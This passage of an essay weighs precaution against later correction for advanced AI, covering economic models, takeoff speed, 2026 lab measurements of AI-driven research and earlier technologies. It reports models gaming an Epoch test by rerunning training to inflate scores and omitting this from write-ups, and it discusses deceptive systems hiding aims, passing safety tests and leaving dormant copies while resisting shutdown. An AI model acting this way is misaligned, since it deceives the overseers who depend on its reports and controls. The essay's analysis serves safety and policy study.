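Defenders of the one-try argument answer that gradual progress helps less than it seems to. In the discussion under *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one of them imagines a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, what the city learns from the baby must still hold for the adult that can burn the city down. A critic in the same discussion replies that two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic argues that anyone who claims alignment methods will fail has to explain what changes when a system becomes able to take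 over, and why that change would break the methods.

The most plausible reason later correction might fail is that a deceptive system has a reason to behave well only until it can take over. Suppose systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their aims, and systems need a much higher level, Y, to take over. Researchers could then study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods would have to work at Y. However, a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected a rival or successor to replace it, and a failed attempt would warn researchers of the danger.

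Another argument in the LessWrong discussion is that many things change at once. In its example, two dozen things differ between the systems people can safely test and the first system that could defeat them. Careful researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six, but miss the remaining six. Even a high success rate on each problem might not be enough. If researchers had a 95% chance of handling each of 24 independent problems, they would have only about a 29% chance of handling them all. With a 99% chance for each, they would have about a 79% chance. But this assumes that any single miss is fatal, which isn't true in most engineering because one safeguard can catch what another misses.

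Alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the separate claim that they can't learn anything useful about it beforehand. He seems right on both points. There will be an untested step, but earlier work can make it less dangerous. The size of the step depends partly on the speed of takeoff. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon, but they must assume much more than an untested step to reach that estimate.

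### The value of learning before acting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a reversible option is worth more than its average payoff suggests when people expect to learn more. For example, a government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley once it has built the dam. An irreversible step gives up this extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, and the loss matters even to people who are indifferent to risk.

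In a simple two-period example, an AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each period if it is safe. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but causes a loss of L in the second.

Suppose nobody can undo deployment. Deploying at once then gives 20 with probability 0.9 and 10 − L with probability 0.1, which averages 19 − 0.1L. Suppose also that waiting one period reveals whether the system is safe. Society gives up the first period's benefit and deploys only if the system is safe, so waiting gives an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better if L is more than 100.

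If people can instead withdraw a dangerous system before the loss occurs, they give up only the second period's benefit. Deploying at once then gives an average of 19 and always beats waiting. This is a simple version of the case for later correction. If society would learn nothing by waiting, deploying later would only lose a period of benefits, so the choice is between deploying now and never deploying, which gives 0.

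| Situation | Deploy now | Hold back | Holding back is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to undo; waiting reveals the truth | 19 − 0.1L | 9 | L > 100 |
| People can undo deployment in time | 19 | 9 | never |
| No way to undo; waiting teaches nothing | 19 − 0.1L | 0 | L > 190 |

For losses between 100 and 190, the only reason to hold back is that society will learn something, which weakens the case for a pause without a plan for using the time. If the loss is much larger than 190, holding back is better even if nobody learns anything.

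The example becomes more realistic if correction works only some of the time. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous and s the probability that people manage to withdraw it in time. If waiting reveals the truth, waiting wins when

p × (1 − s) × L > 10

The left side is the expected loss that people fail to prevent, and the right side is the benefit they give up by waiting one period. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, waiting is better only if L is above 1,000. This explains much of the disagreement about AGI. Someone who thinks correction nearly always works will want to deploy even if the possible loss is large. Someone who puts the loss at a million would want s above 99.99% before deploying, and no record of past successes could establish that for a new kind of system.

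Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a fuller model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In it, many sectors of an economy can switch to a new, more productive technology that may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others may be stuck with the new one. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

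If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong. Private firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough, since some sectors are riskier than others. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a period without disaster is evidence of safety. If only a much more capable AI could cause the disaster, quiet years with weaker systems should reassure people much less than they do in the model.

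In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In one version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. They should stop when the gain from another year of growth no longer exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of what they could lose. If the usefulness of extra consumption falls off slowly (logarithmic utility), the stopping time T solves

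0.10 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.10 × T)

so T is 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much, but they have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the usefulness of extra consumption falls off faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. So the answer depends heavily on how much people want to be very rich. It changes again if AI also saves lives, which greatly increases the risk worth taking.

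In Jones's model, society can switch the AI off at any time before disaster strikes, so no AI system resists correction. The yearly risk also stays the same, which means the model leaves out the possibility that people get better at reducing it.

### The costs of delay

A crude precautionary principle forbids both building AI and slowing it, since either could cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who makes this objection to strong precaution in general, thinks people miss it because they notice only the risks that come easily to mind. In 2026, some people might think first of a rogue AI system, and others of a parent with a cancer that AI could help treat.

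In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein defends a narrower precautionary principle, under which society should pay something extra to avoid harms that are both irreversible and very large, much as an investor pays for an option. The amount should depend on the harm's size and likelihood, and on what society might learn in the meantime. Sunstein adds that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, which belong in the same calculation.

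Delaying AI would cause irreversible harm if AI would otherwise have cured diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The emphasis differs considerably from that of the 2002 paper, partly because Bostrom now counts only the interests of people already alive.

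The simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure shows mainly how much a very long life counts for in an average. At the break-even point, each person would trade 40 years for a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living for many centuries, and most people would surely refuse. With a smaller medical gain, from 40 years to 60, the same formula gives a break-even risk of 33%.

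Bostrom models how long to wait before launching AGI if safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Discounting the distant future makes the best delay longer in the basic model, while giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, makes it shorter.

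These results probably overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate, which is 2.5% for a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive will die several decades from now. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, a one-year delay must bring it below about 18% to be worthwhile at the assumed death rate. At the actual rate, the delay only has to bring the risk below 19.4%, which a year of serious safety work might well achieve.

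Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, also accepts that AI could bring enormous benefits. But in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says he would rather delay a cure for cancer a bit and learn to control the risks first. He adds that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. If so, governments have to start on them before they know when AGI will arrive. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, goes further and calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in the present circumstances.

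Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count. If future generations matter as much as people alive now, extinction is a vastly greater loss than a few years' delay, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves this perspective out. Deaths from delay are irreversible for the people who die, but only a failed launch could end humanity.

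For many settings of his models, Bostrom finds that the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it fully, because researchers could study the real system during the pause. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and much slower gains after that, so the best pause often lasts from some months to a few years.

This proposal works only if people can keep an AGI from being deployed and study it safely. In the models, the catastrophe occurs at launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone deploying them for that purpose, so a pause that begins once AGI exists might begin too late.

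Safety tests could help decide when to end such a pause. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the system's true risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk would therefore pass one test in five. The best policy in the model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. The model's weak point is its assumption that riskier systems fail more often, because a deceptive system that recognised the tests could pass nearly all of them despite having a high risk.

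Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capabilities might increase suddenly once it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. Some of them also favour preparing early, since a government that has never inspected a lab will find it hard to enforce a pause at short notice.

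### Losing control slowly

Irreversible harm can come slowly. In 2002 Bostrom used "whimpers" for futures in which a civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from the things people value. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops a similar worry about present-day institutions. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

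People could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies replace workers because their competitors do. AI-made content comes to dominate culture. States rely increasingly on automated administration, which may be effective but gives citizens little say. Each change can make the others harder to resist, since people who have lost economic importance also have less influence over the state. At some point, people may be unable to take back control even if nearly all of them want to.

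A gradual loss of human control is an awkward case for later correction because it could take decades and still be impossible to fix. People would have plenty of time and might even see what was happening, but they would be losing the power to do anything about it. Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow diffusion to give institutions time to adapt, but that helps only if those institutions still answer to people.

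Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when people feel threatened. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, and in a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses, feedback only makes things worse. Nobody organises effective resistance, and no political movement changes the direction of events. Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they think is happening and what they expect to happen, so serious conflict could break out well before AI reaches the abilities they fear.

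Jedlička is right that a forecast without politics is incomplete, but resistance needs leverage. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and people lose that leverage as AI replaces them. The objection is therefore much stronger for the early stages, when companies and governments still depend on human work, than for the later ones. Conflict could also speed up the loss of control, for example if rival states automated their armies out of fear of each other. Kulveit and colleagues have probably described a real pressure without showing that it will overcome resistance. If it can be stopped, stopping it early should be much easier.

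### Making harm recoverable

Whether people can recover from a harm depends on their preparations as well as on the harm itself. A power cut that would kill patients in a hospital without generators is a nuisance in one that has them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies this idea to AI that operates outside anyone's control. The 2026 international report defines loss of control as cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that the right preparations could make regaining control possible, though still extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

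An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and to operate globally without people it would also need factories and robots. Engineers could build physical and mathematical limits into this infrastructure without having to outsmart a superintelligence. For example, they could design power stations that people can shut down by hand and autonomous machines that reject commands without a cryptographic key. An AI that could not get around such limits would have to rely on methods with a real chance of failing or being noticed, such as persuading people to help it.

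Gruetzemacher recommends different responses for accidents and for AI systems that resist human control. If many AI agents start competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI resists human control, responders would escalate in planned steps, from isolating part of a network to cutting power to whole regions. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring service, because the AI might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

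Cutting the power could itself kill many people, so officials might not dare to order it. Gruetzemacher therefore also wants backup electricity and stocks of food and medicine, so that officials would know they could order a shutdown without causing a second disaster. These preparations would also protect people during storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

In the earlier example, resilience raises s, the chance that people can undo a deployment in time. If p is 0.1 and preparation raises s from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting is the better choice only when the loss is above 1,000, up from 200. Good preparation thus weakens the case for holding AI back. But people have to prepare before the harm occurs, which is closer to precaution than to later correction. And no stockpile would help against a harm that killed everyone before they could respond.

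Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI down, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives reasons to expect that society will still have too little of it. Everyone benefits when society can absorb a shock, but the burden of moving more slowly or keeping spare capacity would fall on a few companies. The labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include much less on how companies and governments would act together after one. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In experiments where groups had to pay jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point was.

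Nuclear safety and pandemic response developed much of their coordination over decades, through experience with real emergencies. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can develop the same way, because the incidents may be too severe and the time to respond too short. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to given scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a lab but failing to improve itself. Companies could post bonds and forfeit them if they didn't act as promised.

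## The argument from fast progress

Mengesha's registry would save time in an emergency, because labs and governments would already have decided what to do. How much that time matters depends on how fast AI improves. Later correction works only if

time from first visible failure to irreversible harm > time to notice + time to agree + time to fix

Suppose noticing a problem takes six months, agreeing on a response takes two years and fixing the problem takes another year. People then need more than three and a half years of warning. Whether they get it depends partly on how early the first failure comes, so fast progress could still leave enough time and slow progress could leave too little. But faster progress does shorten the warning. If the first alarming failure would come four years before the first irreversible harm at the present pace, it would come only two years before at double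 the pace, and a parliament would still need just as long to agree.

### How sudden a takeoff could be

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting AI progress to accelerate. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is a good reason to think AI could contribute to its own improvement, but a weaker reason to think each improvement would come faster than the last, because the next one might also be harder to find.

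Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. One of his reasons was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have achieved vastly more, so a few insights about building minds might have an enormous effect. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and small innovations. He argued that no project could build up such a stock alone, and that firms copy and trade with each other, so a leader would rarely get far ahead.

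They disagreed about how concentrated progress would be as well as how fast. Growth sped up after the arrival of farming and again after industry, and Hanson has suggested from this pattern that a future economy run by machines might double every month or so. Such an economy would change faster than any parliament could respond, even if no firm dominated it. Hanson's view supports competition as a check on AI, but it gives little reason to expect enough time for correction.

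In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition of a slow takeoff: world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and people will put the worse one to use. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%.

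A slow takeoff in this sense would give governments a few years in which AI was plainly transforming the economy. But the measure could miss the start of a takeoff. A lab can use its best models for AI research before it sells them, so research could speed up a great deal before economic output did.

### A model of the feedback

In 2025, Tom Davidson and co-authors at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, modelled that possibility. They asked what happens once AI can do all of AI research and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software, which gets more capability from the same computing power, provides more and better AI researchers. These researchers improve the software further, but good ideas also become harder to find.

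The balance between these two effects depends on r, the return to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to

A^(1 − 1/r)

As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.79 times for r = 1.5 and about 1.35 times for r = 0.7. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both of these cases and in the one between them.

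| Return r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3 weeks | 26 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.5 the doubling times add up to only about 29 months, however many doublings there are. Real software can't improve without limit, so the acceleration would have to stop before then. The first three doublings take half of the 29 months. Anyone watching would by then have seen an eightfold improvement, with most of the change still to come in the following year.

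In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Both estimates depend on limited evidence about r. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

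Limited computing power could reverse the result. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose r = 1.5 when labour and computing power grow together, and each accounts for half of research effort. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the exponent falls from 1/3 to −1/6. Progress then slows gradually instead of exploding, with each doubling taking about 12% longer than the last.

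The length of experiments has only a modest effect on the time available for correction. If training and testing meant that no doubling could take less than three months, ten doublings at r = 1.5 would take about 36 months instead of 26. This limit would prevent the fastest progress near the end, but it would add less than a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it accelerated no further, and doubts that society could handle that. So a low value of r would make superintelligence within months much less likely, but there would still be less time to correct problems than before automation.

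### What the labs measured in 2026

In the model, AI has already taken over research. Several groups tried in 2026 to find out how far AI had actually done so, and their results look contradictory at first.

The highest estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

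The estimate depends on how one makes it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. It also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not be representative. Outsiders can't settle these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

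Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling research work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through better methods and more computing power. If computing power had supplied half the earlier growth and kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving methods requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

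To make a researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work instantly, if the rest took as long as before. OpenAI's figures for the same autumn suggest that its own agents were well short of that. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, working without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

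An agent that fails when working alone can still save a researcher hours, and Anthropic's models may have been ahead, so both sets of figures can be right. But Cotra's tenfold estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, looks more like a high guess than a middling one. OpenAI's researchers certainly find the agents worth paying for. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers there use up to $23,000 worth a day, although OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

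Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely.

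*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to invent a new way to train a model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

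Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still didn't match it, which suggests that carrying out a good idea was also difficult. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar with two unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws what is probably the most important distinction here, between tasks where anyone can easily verify success, on which agents now make progress, and more open-ended research.

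A lab could progress twice as fast even if its AI had no good ideas. Human researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, so an AI that writes the code and monitors the experiments lets them try many more. That would explain why METR found a large speed-up while Epoch found AI to be poor at inventing. It would also mean that an important part of the work, coming up with good ideas, was still limited by people. The feedback in Forethought's model reaches full strength only when people are no longer a bottleneck.

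Davidson similarly distinguishes how soon full automation will come from how fast progress will be afterwards. METR's result led Davidson to expect automation considerably sooner, but to consider an explosion only moderately more likely. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and notes that METR saw no clear bottlenecks ahead. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so outsiders can check this part of the case least.

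The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. AI is helping to build better AI, as Good and Yudkowsky expected. But the acceleration has taken place over a year or so, and several rival companies have models of broadly similar ability, which fits Hanson's picture better than a sudden leap by one project.

### Forecasts and the speed of legislation

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast sharply earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Previously, the member who expected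 the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The new dates warrant caution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in August, so most of the movement came within the next three months. It also depended heavily on one assessment of one company. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. However, METR's figures put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of that scenario. The forecast was too fast in February and too slow in November, so it has no obvious bias in either direction, but its margin of error is wide.

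Legislation rarely moves this fast. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal had no rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. At double the old pace, AI would make ten years' worth of progress in five years. In the case with r = 1.5, the whole explosion takes less than half of those five years.

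Smaller laws can be much quicker. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires transparency from frontier labs, took effect about a year after it was introduced, though legislators had already spent 2024 arguing over SB 1047. In a crisis, legislatures can act within weeks. The US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package in March 2020, about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But legislators already knew how to send people money, and nearly everyone could see the emergency. With AI, they might have to invent a remedy while experts disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

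If the forecasters are right about 2027, a legislature that begins work after an alarming failure will probably finish too late unless the failure is dramatic. If progress continues at double its old pace, a lawmaking process that takes a year could still help, but one that takes five years, like the EU's, might not. The labs seem to see this mismatch between AI progress and lawmaking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that recursive self-improvement, though not inevitable, could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

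### Agreeing on the response in advance

Conditional commitments are the best reply to this problem that doesn't require slowing AI now. People complete the slowest step, agreeing, in advance, so they then need time only to notice a risk and fix it. In the example at the start of this section, this reduces the warning they need from 42 months to 18.

A real commitment has to specify a warning sign and the action that will follow it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement approaches. That is a sensible question, but the document leaves agreement on the answer for later.

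Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is more specific. As Cotra describes it, one threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the company can act before it has proof, as precaution requires.

This threshold was in use in 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated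 a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

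The commitment worked in the sense that a company publicly admitted, shortly before selling shares to the public, that it had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. An outside evaluator had also seen enough internal data to challenge the company. But if METR's suspicion about July is correct, the admission came about four months after the crossing. At double speed, that is as much progress as eight months at the old rate. The delay arose because someone first had to notice the crossing, and a commitment can't remove that step.

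Progress may also become harder to notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for further progress to show clearly. If the threshold is exactly 2, people may argue over whether an estimate of 1.97 counts, even though the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. It would be better to set the threshold low enough that the company has to act while the estimate is still uncertain, and to let someone outside the company decide when it has been reached.

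Secrecy makes that harder but not impossible. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for redacting the details, since publishing them might speed up other labs. But a regulator could see the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

The action also has to match the danger. Later in November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, which might be enough to fix a security flaw but gives a legislature very little time to act. Competition discourages much longer delays, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Governments can reduce this problem by applying the same trigger to every lab, but they would have to pass the law before any lab reached that trigger.

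### Leaving problems to later AI

Fast progress might also shorten the time people need to respond to risks. If AI speeds up research on weapons and on AI itself, it could speed up research on defences too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that people can therefore leave many problems to later, more capable AI, but not those that arrive before the AI that could help, or those where the opportunity to act closes early.

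Suppose a defence would take human researchers ten years to develop, and AI that works ten times as fast will be available in a year. AI could then finish the research two years from now. If people need another year to check the result and put it into use, leaving the problem to AI makes sense as long as the harm is more than three years away. The last of those years is the hardest to shorten because, for example, governments have to trust each other enough to sign a treaty even if AI can draft it in minutes.

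Some choices have to be made earlier for a different reason. Who controls the first very capable systems, and whether anyone else can inspect them, will affect what people can ask those systems to do. A group that had used AI to seize power would have little interest in asking the AI how to share that power. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a gradual loss of control, which would happen over a much longer period.

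Alignment is the most tempting problem to leave to AI and one of the riskiest to leave to it. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye found this when they reviewed the submissions, and could exclude the inflated gains from the models' scores. But alignment research often has no comparable score, especially for predicting how a system will behave once it is powerful enough to escape correction.

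The imbalance could also make the danger come sooner. AI helps most where success is easy to check, and benchmarks can measure much of the work of making models more capable. They can also measure some safety work, such as testing whether a monitor catches a model that breaks its rules, and labs could sensibly give much more of that work to AI. For the rest, people might use weaker systems they already trust to check the work of stronger ones. They could then delegate part of the problem without relying on the honesty of the system they are trying to align, but they would need to know that the weaker system was good enough to catch the stronger one.

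In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

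## What the history of earlier technologies shows

People had to learn how to control earlier technologies from accidents, measurements and experiments, without help from the technologies themselves. This took a few years in some cases and most of a century in others. Technology executives who compare AI with cars and aircraft have picked cases where later correction worked fairly well. Later correction looks much worse in the case of leaded petrol, which is also part of the history of the car.

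The table compares five cases. Later correction mostly worked for aviation and mostly failed for leaded petrol. Governments took some measures to protect the ozone layer before anyone had observed damage to it, and stronger ones afterwards. People may have been too cautious about nuclear power and recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms).

| Case | First warning | First clear harm | Effective action | Damage in between | Could people undo it? |
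|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | Danger obvious from the start | 1908, first passenger death | US laws of 1926, 1938 and 1958 | Thousands of deaths, at most a few hundred at a time | Not the deaths, but they could change aircraft and rules within years |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924, deaths of factory workers | US phase-down from 1973; last country stopped in 2021 | Early deaths and lower intelligence worldwide | They stopped new exposure, but harm to exposed children is permanent |
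| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1985, Antarctic ozone hole | 1987 Montreal Protocol | Thinner ozone layer, more skin cancer | Slowly, by about 2066 over Antarctica |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None known | 1974 pause, 1976 US guidelines | None known | Nothing to undo |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1986, Chernobyl | Tighter rules from 1979; closures in some countries | Up to about 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl, by a UN-backed estimate | Partly; land near Chernobyl is still closed |

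### Aircraft

Airline passenger deaths fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Arnold Barnett of MIT, who calculated these figures with Jan Reig Torra, told MIT News that the risk keeps falling by about 7% a year, halving every decade. He credits better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, as well as training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. The institutions seem to matter a great deal, because airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, yet the death rate per boarding in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times the rate in the best group.

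These institutions did not work well at first. A 1926 law made the US Department of Commerce responsible for both promoting aviation and investigating accidents. When the department's aviation bureau mostly blamed an airline for one crash, Congress investigated and found problems with the bureau's own procedures and navigation aids. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Congress concluded that the bureau was too close to the industry to be objective. In 1938, Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents.

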